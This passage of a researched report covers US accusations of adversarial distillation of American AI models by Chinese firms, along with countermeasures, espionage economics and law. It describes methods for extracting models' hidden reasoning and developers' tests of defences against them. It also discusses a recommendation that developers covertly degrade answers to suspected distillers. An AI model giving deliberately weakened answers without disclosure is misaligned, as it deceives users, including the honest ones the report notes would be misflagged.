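| DeepSeek | From late 2024 | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models | V3 and R1 |
| Moonshot | From mid-2025 | Claude, GPT and Gemini models, including GPT-4o and Claude Fable 5 | Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude and GPT-5 | Customer service and multi-step tasks in its Qwen models |
| MiniMax | No dates reported | Claude, Claude Code and Gemini | M2 |
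| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude and GPT-5 models | Programming in Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Chain-of-thought reasoning |

Part of the advisory repeats what Anthropic had published in February, including MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours, DeepSeek's requests for the reasoning behind finished answers, and the networks of tens of thousands of accounts. The agencies may have checked these findings, but their appearance in both documents is not in itself independent confirmation. The advisory's accusations against StepFun and Z.AI, and those concerning Google's and xAI's models, do not appear in Anthropic's report. Anthropic had separately accused Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign against Claude.

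DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* counts twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly used to train V3 and R1, but at least eight of the twelve did not exist when DeepSeek released them.

| American model on the list | Public release | Early enough for the original V3 or R1? |
|---|---|---|
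| GPT-4 variants | From 2023 | Some of them |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | March and April 2025 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | No |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No |

DeepSeek published updated versions of both models during 2025, R1 in May and V3 several times until December. The agencies may have meant these updates, in which case most of the list could be right. But the later models on the list could not have been used to train the original R1, whose release started the dispute.

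The agencies say that Moonshot used data from Fable 5 to help train Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late for that. Both could be partly right if the data played only a small role, because a developer can add distilled examples in the last weeks of fine-tuning.

The agencies call the widely quoted $5.6 million training cost for V3 "misleading" because it leaves out the cost of data from "extensive malicious distillation". In its technical report, DeepSeek describes the figure as the price of renting chips for the final training run, and explicitly excludes earlier research and experiments. Many commentators treated it as the cost of the whole project, which DeepSeek had not claimed.

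Buying the answers would have added little to DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure. OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens of output from o1 at the end of 2024. At that price, a set of answers as large as R1's would have cost about $384,000, or 7 percent of the figure, before counting the input and any answers that DeepSeek threw away. Distillation mainly saves the research behind the teacher model, which never appears on the customer's bill. Salaries and failed experiments are probably much larger omissions from DeepSeek's figure than the price of the answers.

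The agencies wrote that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the six companies' development strategy. The published accounts describe what the companies allegedly took and how they organised the effort, which is evidence that they valued the data, but the accounts don't measure how much any model improved. The agencies also make the same claim about all six companies, although by Anthropic's figures MiniMax used Claude almost ninety times as much as DeepSeek did.

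**Government awareness.** The agencies say the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld notes that the agencies present no direct evidence that the state directed or coordinated the campaigns, and that awareness is itself an inference. That inference was easy to make by September 2026, because Anthropic had publicly accused three of the companies in February and American officials had raised the matter with Chinese regulators in July. It would be more significant if Chinese officials had known of the campaigns in 2024 or 2025, but the published accounts contain no evidence about that period.

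Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The Next Web reports that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

### Chinese papers and patents

In November 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Its report, which NDTV carried, is useful because many of the documents come from the people who did the distilling, who had no reason to exaggerate it.

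In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with another OpenAI model, and training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on the resulting 10,750 examples. Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. In a February 2026 paper, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents, then training a smaller model on those plans to organise programming work.

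These projects were open about their methods and, where the numbers are known, small. MiniMax's alleged exchanges with Claude were about 1,200 times as numerous as the first project's examples. The papers show that using American models as teachers was normal practice at leading Chinese institutions, and that Alibaba used them this way for its own models. They do not confirm the secret campaigns. Researchers in other countries publish similar work, though OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its output to develop competing models.

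Reuters also found software that automates distillation, and workers who specialize in preparing the training material. A former Alibaba engineer explained that distillation appeals to a company short of chips because an American model answers a difficult question once, and the Chinese team can reuse that answer in training as often as it likes. The Shanghai researchers, however, warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

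Government documents in the review encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for industry, but contain no instruction to distil American models. Eight government agencies included distillation in a policy package for manufacturing in January 2026. A factory could follow that policy by distilling a Chinese model, so the policy is evidence that the government supports the technique, but not that it supports breaking American companies' terms.

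At the July meeting in Chengdu, American officials warned that some of the collecting could amount to intellectual property theft. Their Chinese counterparts defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against theft but made no firm commitment, according to a US official. Chinese developers have since asked their industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection, according to one person familiar with the discussions.

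The same US official said the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations called it one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and none offered a measurement of distillation's effect.

### Countermeasures and their costs

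Developers could stop most distillation by not selling access to their best models, but Lambert thinks they are unlikely to do this because the API is a basic product for them. He wrote in February that restricting distillation completely seemed almost impossible while anyone could buy access. Brockman was more hopeful in July, saying that technology could solve the problem, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026).

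**Identity checks and monitoring.** Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which distillers exploited most often. Stricter checks burden honest students and small companies, and transfer stations can pay people to pass them. The US agencies advise developers to look for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum use and groups of accounts that behave alike. Honest companies can produce the same patterns when they start a large project or give all their staff the same software.

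OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. That number reflects both how much activity OpenAI detects and how easily the operators replace the accounts they lose.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, describes a test in which automated attackers tried to recover a model's reasoning from an earlier request. They succeeded 54 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2 percent of the time against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. When they tried to recover the reasoning for the current request, their success rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 percent. OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, so attackers using other methods may do better.

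Anthropic reported in October that distillers were extracting 90 to 99% fewer reasoning tokens than before. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* explains that the company now prevents older, less protected models from reading the reasoning of new ones, and that new API accounts can no longer alter some earlier parts of a conversation. Anthropic also uses filters to detect extraction attempts, and sometimes bans accounts within two hours of a campaign starting. It measured the decline only on its own platform, so distillers may have moved to other providers. The company does not know how long the defences will hold against new methods.

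An experiment at OpenAI suggests that rivals can still learn a good deal from ordinary answers, so hiding the reasoning helps less than these percentages imply. The company trained two copies of a student model on programming and cyber-defence tasks. One copy saw the teacher's exact reasoning, and the other saw only what customers normally see, including summaries. The first usually did better after fine-tuning. After further reinforcement learning, it was ahead only with the largest amount of compute tested, and the second copy did better with less, according to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*.

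Anthropic's measures against distillation also affect legitimate customers. Anthropic tells them that editing earlier parts of a conversation is a common distillation technique. Some have had to rewrite their software, and a temporary workaround can significantly increase the amount of text the model generates. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that since 24 September Anthropic has also charged for some of the requests it blocks, even if the customer gets no answer. The charge is meant to make repeated attempts expensive, but the filters also block some legitimate requests. Anthropic puts this error rate below 0.1 percent.

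Anthropic loses revenue too. It says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic, which is several times Lambert's estimate for the February campaigns. Some of that traffic probably came from students and programmers who use the same transfer stations as distillers.

When one route closes, the operators' software automatically switches to another, so a company that acts alone mostly diverts them to its competitors. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun to share information about distillation attempts, according to Built In's *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*. OpenAI also passes its findings to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and to the government. The US agencies want cloud providers and aggregators to take part, but SecureWorld notes that the agencies did not say who should organise this or what legal protection the companies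 would have. Sharing customer details could raise privacy problems, and a customer whom one company flags by mistake could lose access to several services.

The agencies also recommend that developers alter the answers they give to suspected distillers without telling them, because a distiller who found out would switch to another account. A model might reason less deeply, reach the correct answer by a different route or vary its style, which would make the text less useful for training. Distillers who test answers against problems they have already solved may still notice.

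Honest customers are less likely to run such tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service has one million accounts, 1,000 of them held by distillers. A filter that catches 90 percent of the distillers and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else would flag 900 distillers and 999 honest customers, so more than half of the people getting worse answers would have done nothing wrong. A blocked customer can complain, but a customer given a slightly worse answer may use it in a medical study or software without learning that the developer weakened it.

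The agencies say that developers should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when they change a model's answers. To do that, developers have to recognise these users, but a researcher who tests a model with thousands of similar questions looks much like a distiller. Developers could reduce the harm by giving altered answers only to accounts that a person has reviewed, and by openly blocking other suspected accounts so that their owners can appeal.

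## What earlier industrial espionage achieved

Nobody outside the Chinese developers knows how much distillation improved their models. The evidence is better for some earlier thefts of technology, including those by one government programme whose records survived almost complete.

Some former officials think the effect of theft has been enormous. Shedd (2026), a former acting head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, told a House committee that China's economy grew from $1.3 trillion in 2001 to nearly $21 trillion in 2025. He considers a state campaign to steal foreign technology a much more credible explanation for this growth than long-term planning or China's strength in manufacturing. The effects economists have been able to measure are much smaller.

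### East Germany's spies in the West

During the Cold War, Western governments restricted exports of advanced technology to communist countries. As the restrictions tightened, East Germany relied more and more on its security ministry, the Stasi, to get technology by spying. By the end of 1988, the Stasi's department for science and technology had about 260 full-time staff. Most of its informants in the West were salaried employees, often engineers in middle-ranking jobs. One worked for the American chip company Texas Instruments.

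The Stasi recorded every item it received in a database, with the date, the source's code name and keywords for the contents. The database survived the collapse of East Germany by luck, and it lists 189,725 items from 1970 to 1989. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used the keywords to work out which industries each item concerned. They then compared the flow of information with each industry's total factor productivity, which is the output it gets from a given amount of labour and equipment. In simplified form, their equation was:

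change in an industry's productivity gap with West Germany = b × (stolen information received earlier ÷ the industry's output) + effects of research spending and of the initial gap + everything else

If b is negative, the gap shrank more in industries that received more stolen information.

A negative b could be misleading if the Stasi had sent its spies to industries that were about to improve anyway. To check this, the two economists counted only information from informants who were already in place at the start of the period. They also used the sudden loss of informants, which cut off information for reasons unrelated to the industry's prospects. Both tests gave somewhat larger effects than the basic comparison. The spying also had no effect on West Germany's productivity gap with other rich countries, so the result doesn't come from West German industries slowing down when the Stasi was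 interested in them.

They concluded that without the spying, East German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower relative to West Germany's at the end of the Cold War. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) expresses the same result as productivity about 15 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, and estimates the return at roughly 10 billion euros a year. Most of the benefit came from relatively few high-quality items.

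The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In an earlier version of their paper, Glitz and Meyersson (2017) estimated that the productivity gap between West and East Germany, which was 189 percent in 1989, would have been 6.3 percentage points larger without espionage. That means East German productivity would have been only 2 or 3 percent lower relative to West Germany's, a much smaller effect than in the final version.

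Even the final estimate is small compared with Shedd's claim. China's economy grew about sixteenfold in the period he describes. If theft had raised its output by 15 percent, as in East Germany, the economy would still have grown about fourteenfold without it. The comparison is rough because the countries and periods differ so much, but theft would have to have raised China's output far more than East Germany's to explain most of the growth.

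Electronics was the Stasi's main target. According to the 2017 version, East Germany's productivity gap in electronics was 416 percent in 1989 and would have been 562 percent without espionage. Espionage kept the industry from falling further behind, but the industry never came close to catching up.

Stealing also displaced East Germany's own research. Industries that received more stolen information tended to produce fewer patents. The historian Kristie Macrakis, whose work Glitz and Meyersson discuss, considers the programme a failure because the secrecy of spying clashed with the openness science needs, and money went into stealing technology instead of developing it. The two economists consider it a success because the gain in productivity remained after they had taken all the information into account. Both judgements may be right over different periods, since a country can raise its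 output for years by copying while it loses the ability to invent. East Germany collapsed before anyone could observe the longer-term result.

The Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage* lists several reasons why the findings may not apply today, including East Germany's planned economy, the trade embargo and changes in how spies work. The embargo probably matters most. It left East German factories with few legal ways to get Western technology, so a stolen document often had no substitute. A Chinese company today can usually learn the same thing legally, so a stolen document may add less.

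The Soviet Union, which faced the same embargo, had more trouble using what it stole. According to The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017), Soviet acquisitions often led to technical dead ends.

### Why a stolen design may not be enough

One explanation for such failures is that the technology has become too complex to copy from documents. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) makes this argument about weapons. It compares Imperial Germany, which quickly matched Britain's new battleships before the First World War, with China, which struggled for decades to match the American F-22 stealth fighter despite cyber espionage and far better access to foreign technology than Germany had.

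They argue that copying saves time and money only if the imitator can fairly easily acquire the necessary factories, laboratories and skilled staff, and if the inventor's know-how spreads before the technology becomes obsolete. Complexity makes both less likely. A combat aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. There are about 125,000 possible pairs among 500 parts, and about 45 billion among 300,000. Most of those pairs never interact, but engineers have to find the ones that do. Three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar.

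A spy ring in the US Navy helped the Soviet Union learn how to make the quiet propellers of American submarines, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to produce them. A subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba later sold the Soviet Union suitable machines in breach of export controls.

Know-how is harder to buy than a machine because so much of it is tacit. Engineers who develop a weapon make thousands of choices about materials, suppliers and methods, and cannot always explain why one works better than another. Andrea and Mauro Gilli quote the former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors, who wrote that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". Gady (2019) asked in *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority* whether this meant that fears of Chinese hacking were exaggerated. Mauro Gilli replied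 that having a foreign design is much better than not having it, but that stolen designs may be out of date, lack technical details or contain instructions that outsiders cannot understand.

The most common objection they heard came from political scientists, who held that a state can master any technology if it wants to enough. Gilli answered that some skills take a long time to learn however much a government spends. For example, he said, China had spent more than $20 billion on jet engines in a decade, and the engines still exploded in ground tests.

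Robert Farley, a scholar of military technology, made a different objection in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019). He argued that legal barriers, such as export controls and intellectual property law, also keep technology from spreading. If these account for much of China's delay, complexity explains less of it. Farley also thought the argument neglected the arms trade, through which countries can buy weapons and learn from them. The two researchers replied in The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that China was behind in engines and aerospace software as well as in stealth.

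Events since 2019 have weakened their prediction that the American lead would last. The Strategist's *Rising dragon, slumbering Sam*, from an Australian defence think tank, reports that China's long effort to build its own high-performance engines is producing results. Roggeveen (2026), in *China's Military Is Now Leading*, argues that China has gone from imitating Western military technology to leading in several fields. This is compatible with the two researchers' weaker claim that countries can catch up with enough time and effort. If so, complexity delays imitators by years but does not stop them permanently. It is unknown how much stolen designs shortened China's delay.

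Some knowledge is about how to use a technology, not how to build it. A US Air Force analysis, reported in Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026), concludes that China sees advanced technology as the basis of American stealth, and that the real advantage came from combining stealth with the rest of an air campaign. This is one air force's opinion of a rival, and it would be hard to test without a war.

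### Micron, UMC and Fujian Jinhua

Memory chips are a closer comparison for AI than fighter aircraft, because companies make them for a commercial market and AI systems depend on them. DRAM is the working memory of almost every computer. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked DRAM chips, supplies data to AI chips fast enough to keep them computing.

Fujian Jinhua, a state-owned Chinese company, set out to make DRAM with technology that the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC was developing for it. UMC had hired three people from the Taiwanese subsidiary of Micron, the main American memory maker, according to TechPowerUp's *IP Theft* (2020). In September 2018, a US grand jury indicted both companies and three individuals for conspiring to steal Micron's trade secrets, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. Prosecutors alleged that one of the recruits, a former president of the Micron subsidiary,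 had arranged the partnership and later took charge of Jinhua's DRAM factory, which would have given Jinhua an experienced manager as well as documents.

The two companies' cases ended differently. UMC pleaded guilty on 28 October 2020 and agreed to pay $60 million and help prosecute Jinhua, according to the Department of Justice's *Taiwan Company Pleads Guilty to Trade Secret Theft in Criminal Case*. It admitted one count of receiving and possessing a stolen trade secret. In return, according to UMC (2020), prosecutors dropped the original indictment, which included conspiracy to commit economic espionage.

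Judge Maxine Chesney tried Jinhua without a jury and acquitted it of all charges in February 2024, ruling that prosecutors had not proved that it misappropriated Micron's data, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges*. UMC admitted having a stolen trade secret, but no criminal court has found that Jinhua stole or used one.

By then Jinhua had lost its chance to become a major producer. *Taiwan’s UMC to Pay $60m Fine to Settle US Trade Secrets Case* (Cheng and Li, 2020) describes it as a company "once expected" to challenge Samsung and other market leaders. In 2018 the US government barred it from buying American components, software and technology, according to GDN Online's *Chinese firm Fujian Jinhua cleared of US allegations*. A modern memory factory needs American machines, so whatever Jinhua had learned from Micron, lawfully or not, was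 of little use without them.

### Samsung and CXMT

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), another Chinese DRAM maker, did much better. South Korean prosecutors say it did so using technology stolen from Samsung.

Prosecutors indicted a former Samsung department head named Kim in January 2024, and he received a seven-year prison sentence for his part in the first leak. DigiTimes reports that Kim obtained Samsung's technical data for the first phase of CXMT's DRAM development, with help from people still at the company. In May 2025, prosecutors indicted a former Samsung researcher named Jeon in the same case.

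In December 2025 South Korean prosecutors indicted ten more people, including a former Samsung executive, and held five of them in custody, according to Reuters. Prosecutors say a researcher leaving Samsung for CXMT copied out hundreds of steps of the process for making DRAM by hand, which leaves no trace in the logs that record uploads and downloads. The group allegedly used shell companies and kept moving offices to avoid attention. Prosecutors also accuse CXMT of getting technology from SK Hynix, the other large Korean memory maker, through a subcontractor in June 2020, according to Particle News' *South Korea indicts 10 over alleged Samsung DRAM secrets leaked*.

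The alleged theft covered Samsung's process for "10-nanometre-class" DRAM. Samsung spent about five years and 1.6 trillion won (roughly $1.1 billion) developing it and was the only company mass-producing such chips at the time, according to TechSpot's *Ten former Samsung employees charged over DRAM technology*. CXMT could avoid many of the experiments that Samsung had paid for, but it did not save the whole sum, because it still had to build factories and get the process to work in them.

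The engineers probably mattered as much as the notes. DigiTimes reports that one of the accused leads the second phase of CXMT's development project, another manages a team there and a third holds a senior post. A written process can specify temperatures, gases and timings, but a factory with different machines has to adjust them. Engineers who have solved these problems before know which settings matter and what a fault is likely to mean. They would still have been valuable without the notes, but nobody can remember hundreds of steps exactly, so CXMT would have had to rediscover much of the detail.

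By late 2025 CXMT was China's leading DRAM maker and the fourth largest in the world, producing up to about 280,000 wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) a month, according to industry estimates cited by Particle News. OODA Loop's *Prosecutors Indict Former Samsung Executive and Others for Leaking ‘K-Semiconductor’ Technology* reports that prosecutors credit the stolen process with getting CXMT to mass production. They also say the leak helped prepare the way for Chinese HBM.

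The claim is plausible, but prosecutors have an interest in making the theft look important. CXMT also had lawful advantages. It bought machines abroad, received money from the Chinese state, and in 2019 licensed patents that had belonged to Qimonda, a bankrupt German memory maker. It could sell to China's electronics companies, which are among the world's largest buyers of memory. There is no public estimate of how much later CXMT would have reached mass production without Samsung's process.

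### What the victims lost

Prosecutors estimate that the leak cost Samsung about 5 trillion won (roughly $3.5 billion) in sales in 2024 alone. That estimate depends on how many of CXMT's customers would otherwise have bought from Samsung, rather than from SK Hynix or Micron, or not at all.

Kao and Tadepalli (2026), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, tried to measure losses more systematically. They collected 164 publicly known cases of attempted espionage against companies, mostly American. The thief delivered the information in 126 cases and failed in 38. China was the attributed source in 129 cases, and the semiconductor industry was the most frequent target. They then compared the victims with other companies in the same industry.

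Within five years, companies that lost information had about 40 percent less revenue than the comparison suggests they would have had otherwise. Their research spending fell by a similar amount, though more slowly and with more uncertainty. Companies where the attempt failed showed no such decline. This is the study's best evidence that theft caused the losses, because both groups had attracted spies and looked similar beforehand. It is not conclusive, since a badly run company may be both easier to steal from and more likely to decline. The average loss is also surprisingly large given that more than half of the victims were among the three largest public companies in their industry.

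The losses occurred only in cases where the victim claimed above-average damages, and they were greatest in industries that spend relatively little on research. Kao and Tadepalli suggest that stolen technology keeps its value longer in these slow-moving industries than in fast-moving ones, where it would soon have become obsolete anyway. They acknowledge other explanations, such as thinner profit margins in older industries.

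The study found no sign that China's exports grew as a result of the thefts. The thieves may still have gained, because export figures leave out sales within China, where a memory maker, for example, might have many customers. China's exports also rose in industries where the theft had failed, so it is hard to know what would have happened without theft. American exports in the targeted industries fell by 40 percent over ten years. Kao and Tadepalli (2025) had put that fall at 60 percent in a draft less than three months earlier, so the figure is far from settled.

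Part of the difficulty is the delay between a theft and its effects. Lyons (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that years can pass before a thief has a product to sell, and more before the victim notices lost contracts or thinner margins. By then the market has changed in many other ways. Lyons added that executives who concentrate on quarterly earnings tend to neglect a threat that develops this slowly.

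### The estimate of $225 to $600 billion a year

The Commission on the Theft of American Intellectual Property, a private group of former officials and business leaders, estimated in 2017 that intellectual property theft costs the United States $225 billion to $600 billion a year. The commission called China the main offender, but its estimate also includes theft by others. American politicians and officials often cite these figures, and many attribute the entire amount to China.

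| Part of the estimate | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of trade secrets | $180 billion | $540 billion |
| Counterfeit goods and pirated software | About $45 billion | About $60 billion |
| Total | $225 billion | $600 billion |

The trade secret figures come from assuming that theft costs 1 to 3 percent of America's gross domestic product (GDP). The commission took these percentages from a 2014 study by the accounting firm PwC and the Center for Responsible Enterprise and Trade. The two organizations had no direct count of thefts or losses. They looked at estimates for other illicit activities, such as tax evasion, corruption and drug trafficking, and reasoned that trade secret theft might be of a similar size.

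An estimate calculated as a percentage of GDP cannot show whether theft is rising or falling. American GDP was about $30 trillion in 2025, so the same percentages would put trade secret theft at $300 billion to $900 billion even if nobody had stolen anything since 2017.

Losses are also hard to define. The owner of a stolen secret still has it and may go on making money from it, so the cost of developing it can greatly overstate the damage. Someone who buys a cheap counterfeit might never have bought the original. And if one American company loses sales to another, the country as a whole may lose little.

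Other estimates vary so widely that the true damage is unclear. Glitz and Meyersson's 2017 version cites an FBI-based estimate of $19 billion a year and notes that it is at the low end of a wide range. The US Trade Representative estimated that China's technology practices, which include more than theft, caused at least $50 billion in harm. The Cipher Brief's *The U.S. Needs a More Accurate Estimate of China's Commercial Espionage* calls the range of $225 to $600 billion "absurdly low" and puts the damage in the trillions.

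Known cases are only part of the total, as The Cipher Brief points out, because spies try not to get caught. Undetected theft makes every estimate uncertain, including one in the trillions. Kao and Tadepalli, who have one of the largest collections of cases, decline to give a total because undiscovered thefts may differ greatly from the public ones. No reliable national figure exists, but their results support the narrower claim that some companies suffered large losses.

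### What successful takers already had

East German espionage brought the largest gains in industries that were already close to the West German level. Engineers in those industries could understand what the spies sent, and their factories could use it. This pattern is the best statistical evidence that theft adds to a thief's existing abilities more than it replaces them.

The individual cases fit this pattern. The Soviet navy had information about propellers but not the machines to make them. Jinhua had access to experienced engineers but lost access to American equipment. CXMT had engineers, equipment and a large market, and became a major producer. Linwei Ding's start-up had neither the staff nor the equipment to use the chip designs he stole from Google.

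A country or company that takes technology also needs enough customers to justify the expense. Japan developed its F-2 fighter from the American F-16 in lawful cooperation with the United States, its ally. Gilli and Gilli cite a judgement that the F-2 was no better than the F-16C and cost at least twice as much to build. They blame a lack of know-how, but Japan also bought fewer than 100 of the aircraft and exported none, so the development cost was spread over few aircraft. CXMT, by contrast, could spread its costs over hundreds of thousands of wafers a month.

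These are only a few cases, and they became public partly because the theft or the failure was conspicuous. They would not include a company that stole a small improvement and used it quietly. Such a company would also need much less new equipment and staff than one trying to build an entire industry.

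## What law and sanctions can reach

An American court can do little to a company in Beijing unless the company has staff, customers or money in a place where the court's orders can be enforced. American developers can still sue the company, and prosecutors can still charge it. The US government also increasingly uses export controls and financial sanctions, which forbid others to deal with the company.

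| Remedy | What it requires | Can it touch a company with no US presence? |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal prosecution | Proof beyond reasonable doubt, and for individuals an arrest | Prosecutors can file charges but seldom get a trial |
| Civil trade secret suit | A real secret and improper means of getting it | Only if a US court has jurisdiction, and damages are hard to collect |
| Contract claim | A defendant who accepted the terms and broke them | Same difficulty |
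| Computer-misuse law | Access without authorisation | Same difficulty |
| Copyright | A human author and copying of the protected work | Same difficulty, and a weak claim to a model's answers |
| Export-control listing | Reasonable cause to suspect a threat to US interests | Yes, by cutting off American goods |
| Financial sanctions | An official finding under a sanctions law | Yes, by cutting off American money and business partners |

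### Prosecutions and lawsuits

American courts generally do not try people in their absence, so an indictment of someone in China mainly limits where that person can safely travel. A company can answer charges through its lawyers, as Fujian Jinhua did, but one without American assets may lose little by ignoring the charges.

To convict someone of economic espionage, prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended to benefit a foreign government. The judge in Linwei Ding's case found that they had not proved this, and the Justice Department is appealing his decision, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ordinary trade secret theft does not require this proof, so prosecutors could charge a distiller with that instead, but they would still need a trade secret and a defendant within reach.

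A civil suit needs less proof than a prosecution, but the owner of the secret also has to collect the damages, and Chinese courts have enforced few American judgments. The National Law Review's *The First Use of Economic Sanctions to Target Intellectual Property Theft* notes that lawsuits and prosecutions both tend to fall short when the people who took or profited from a secret are overseas.

The terms of service of both Anthropic and OpenAI restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing models, but these contracts bind only those who accept them. A Chinese developer that buys a finished set of answers from a transfer station may never have accepted them. Damages would also be hard to calculate, since somebody usually paid for the answers.

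The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, punishes access without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to use a system do not break this law merely by using the system for a forbidden purpose. That makes it hard to treat every breach of terms of service as hacking. The act clearly covers logging in with a stolen password, but it is less clear whether it covers opening an account under a false name. Just Security suggests that the act may fit distillation through fraudulent accounts better than trade secret law does. According to CNAS, such accounts may also involve wire fraud, and handling payments for them could be money laundering.

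In December 2024 Microsoft sued the operators of a transfer station, who had resold stolen logins for OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud. Customers used the logins to make sexual deepfakes, so the case was not about distillation. According to CNAS, the named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom. A company that sues such a group has to pursue people in several legal systems, and the operators can start again under another name.

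### Is distillation theft?

Distillation is not illegal in itself, as NDTV notes, and American courts have not settled whether adversarial distillation is theft.

The case for calling distillation theft starts with deception, because misrepresentation is an improper means of acquiring a secret under American trade secret law. Anthropic says the distillers it caught used thousands of fraudulent accounts. The developer also has to show that there was a secret, and the best candidate is a model's hidden reasoning. OpenAI encrypts its models' chain of thought, which is a reasonable measure to protect it, and the text is valuable because rivals could train on it. Tricking a model into writing out this text is similar to tricking an employee into reading out a confidential document.

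Ordinary answers are harder to describe as secret, because the developer sells them to any customer it accepts. *Compulife v. Newman* (2020) may help developers. In that case, a federal appeals court held that using software to collect millions of insurance quotes from a website could be misappropriation, even though anyone could look up a single quote. A developer could argue that millions of answers together reveal something that one answer does not. But the quotes came from a secret database that a competitor could largely rebuild by collecting enough of them, whereas a set of answers does not contain the model's weights, and the student model has to learn its own.

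The other arguments against calling distillation theft are also strong. A distiller who bought access honestly could call it a form of reverse engineering, which is lawful. Copyright gives the developer little help, because the US Copyright Office does not register machine-written text without enough human authorship. OpenAI and Anthropic also assign to the customer whatever rights they have in their models' answers.

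The legal claim is therefore strongest for hidden reasoning and weakest for ordinary answers. This is a problem for the developers because Moonshot's alleged attempt to extract OpenAI's hidden reasoning was small, while MiniMax's alleged campaign was far larger and mostly collected answers that Claude wrote for the customer to read. Lying to get an account may be fraud in both cases, even if a court decided that the answers were not secret.

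People who want tougher action have often asked for new laws, which suggests they doubt the existing ones. In May 2025 Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, urged Congress to make it a crime to intentionally distil a model in breach of its terms of service. A House committee on China wants the Commerce Department to "treat model extraction as industrial espionage", according to Bloomberg's *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. The committee also recommends referring cases to the Justice Department for possible prosecution.

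### The charge of a double standard

On 9 September 2026, the day after three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless and without legal basis. According to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, the ministry said distillation is a neutral technique through which models everywhere learn from one another, and that American companies use it too. It said that calling distillation an attack only when Chinese companies do it is a double standard.

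The ministry is right that distillation can be legitimate, and the American agencies agree. Its reported statement does not address the fraudulent accounts, which are the main American complaint. The ministry had also said in July that many American companies used Chinese models for distillation, but Chen and Li name none of them. Even if the claim is true, the distillation may have been permitted, because Chinese developers publish many of their best models and the licence for DeepSeek-R1 expressly allows it. WYSU's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models* (2026) mentions that Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built a product on an open-weight model that Moonshot had released to the public.

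American developers are themselves accused of stealing training data, a charge that is harder for them to answer. They trained their models on books, articles and websites, often without asking the owners and sometimes against the websites' terms. Just Security reports that when Anthropic published its accusations in February 2026, Elon Musk called the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Musk's company xAI competes with Anthropic, but many writers and publishers make the same complaint.

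The developers usually reply that training is fair use, an exception in American copyright law for uses that turn a work into something substantially new. In June 2025 a federal judge in San Francisco accepted this for Anthropic's training on books, but not for the millions of pirated copies it had kept. Anthropic later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. Anthropic argues that distillation becomes a problem when competitors use it to acquire another company's abilities at a fraction of the time and cost, and a novelist whose books helped to train a chatbot could make a similar argument.

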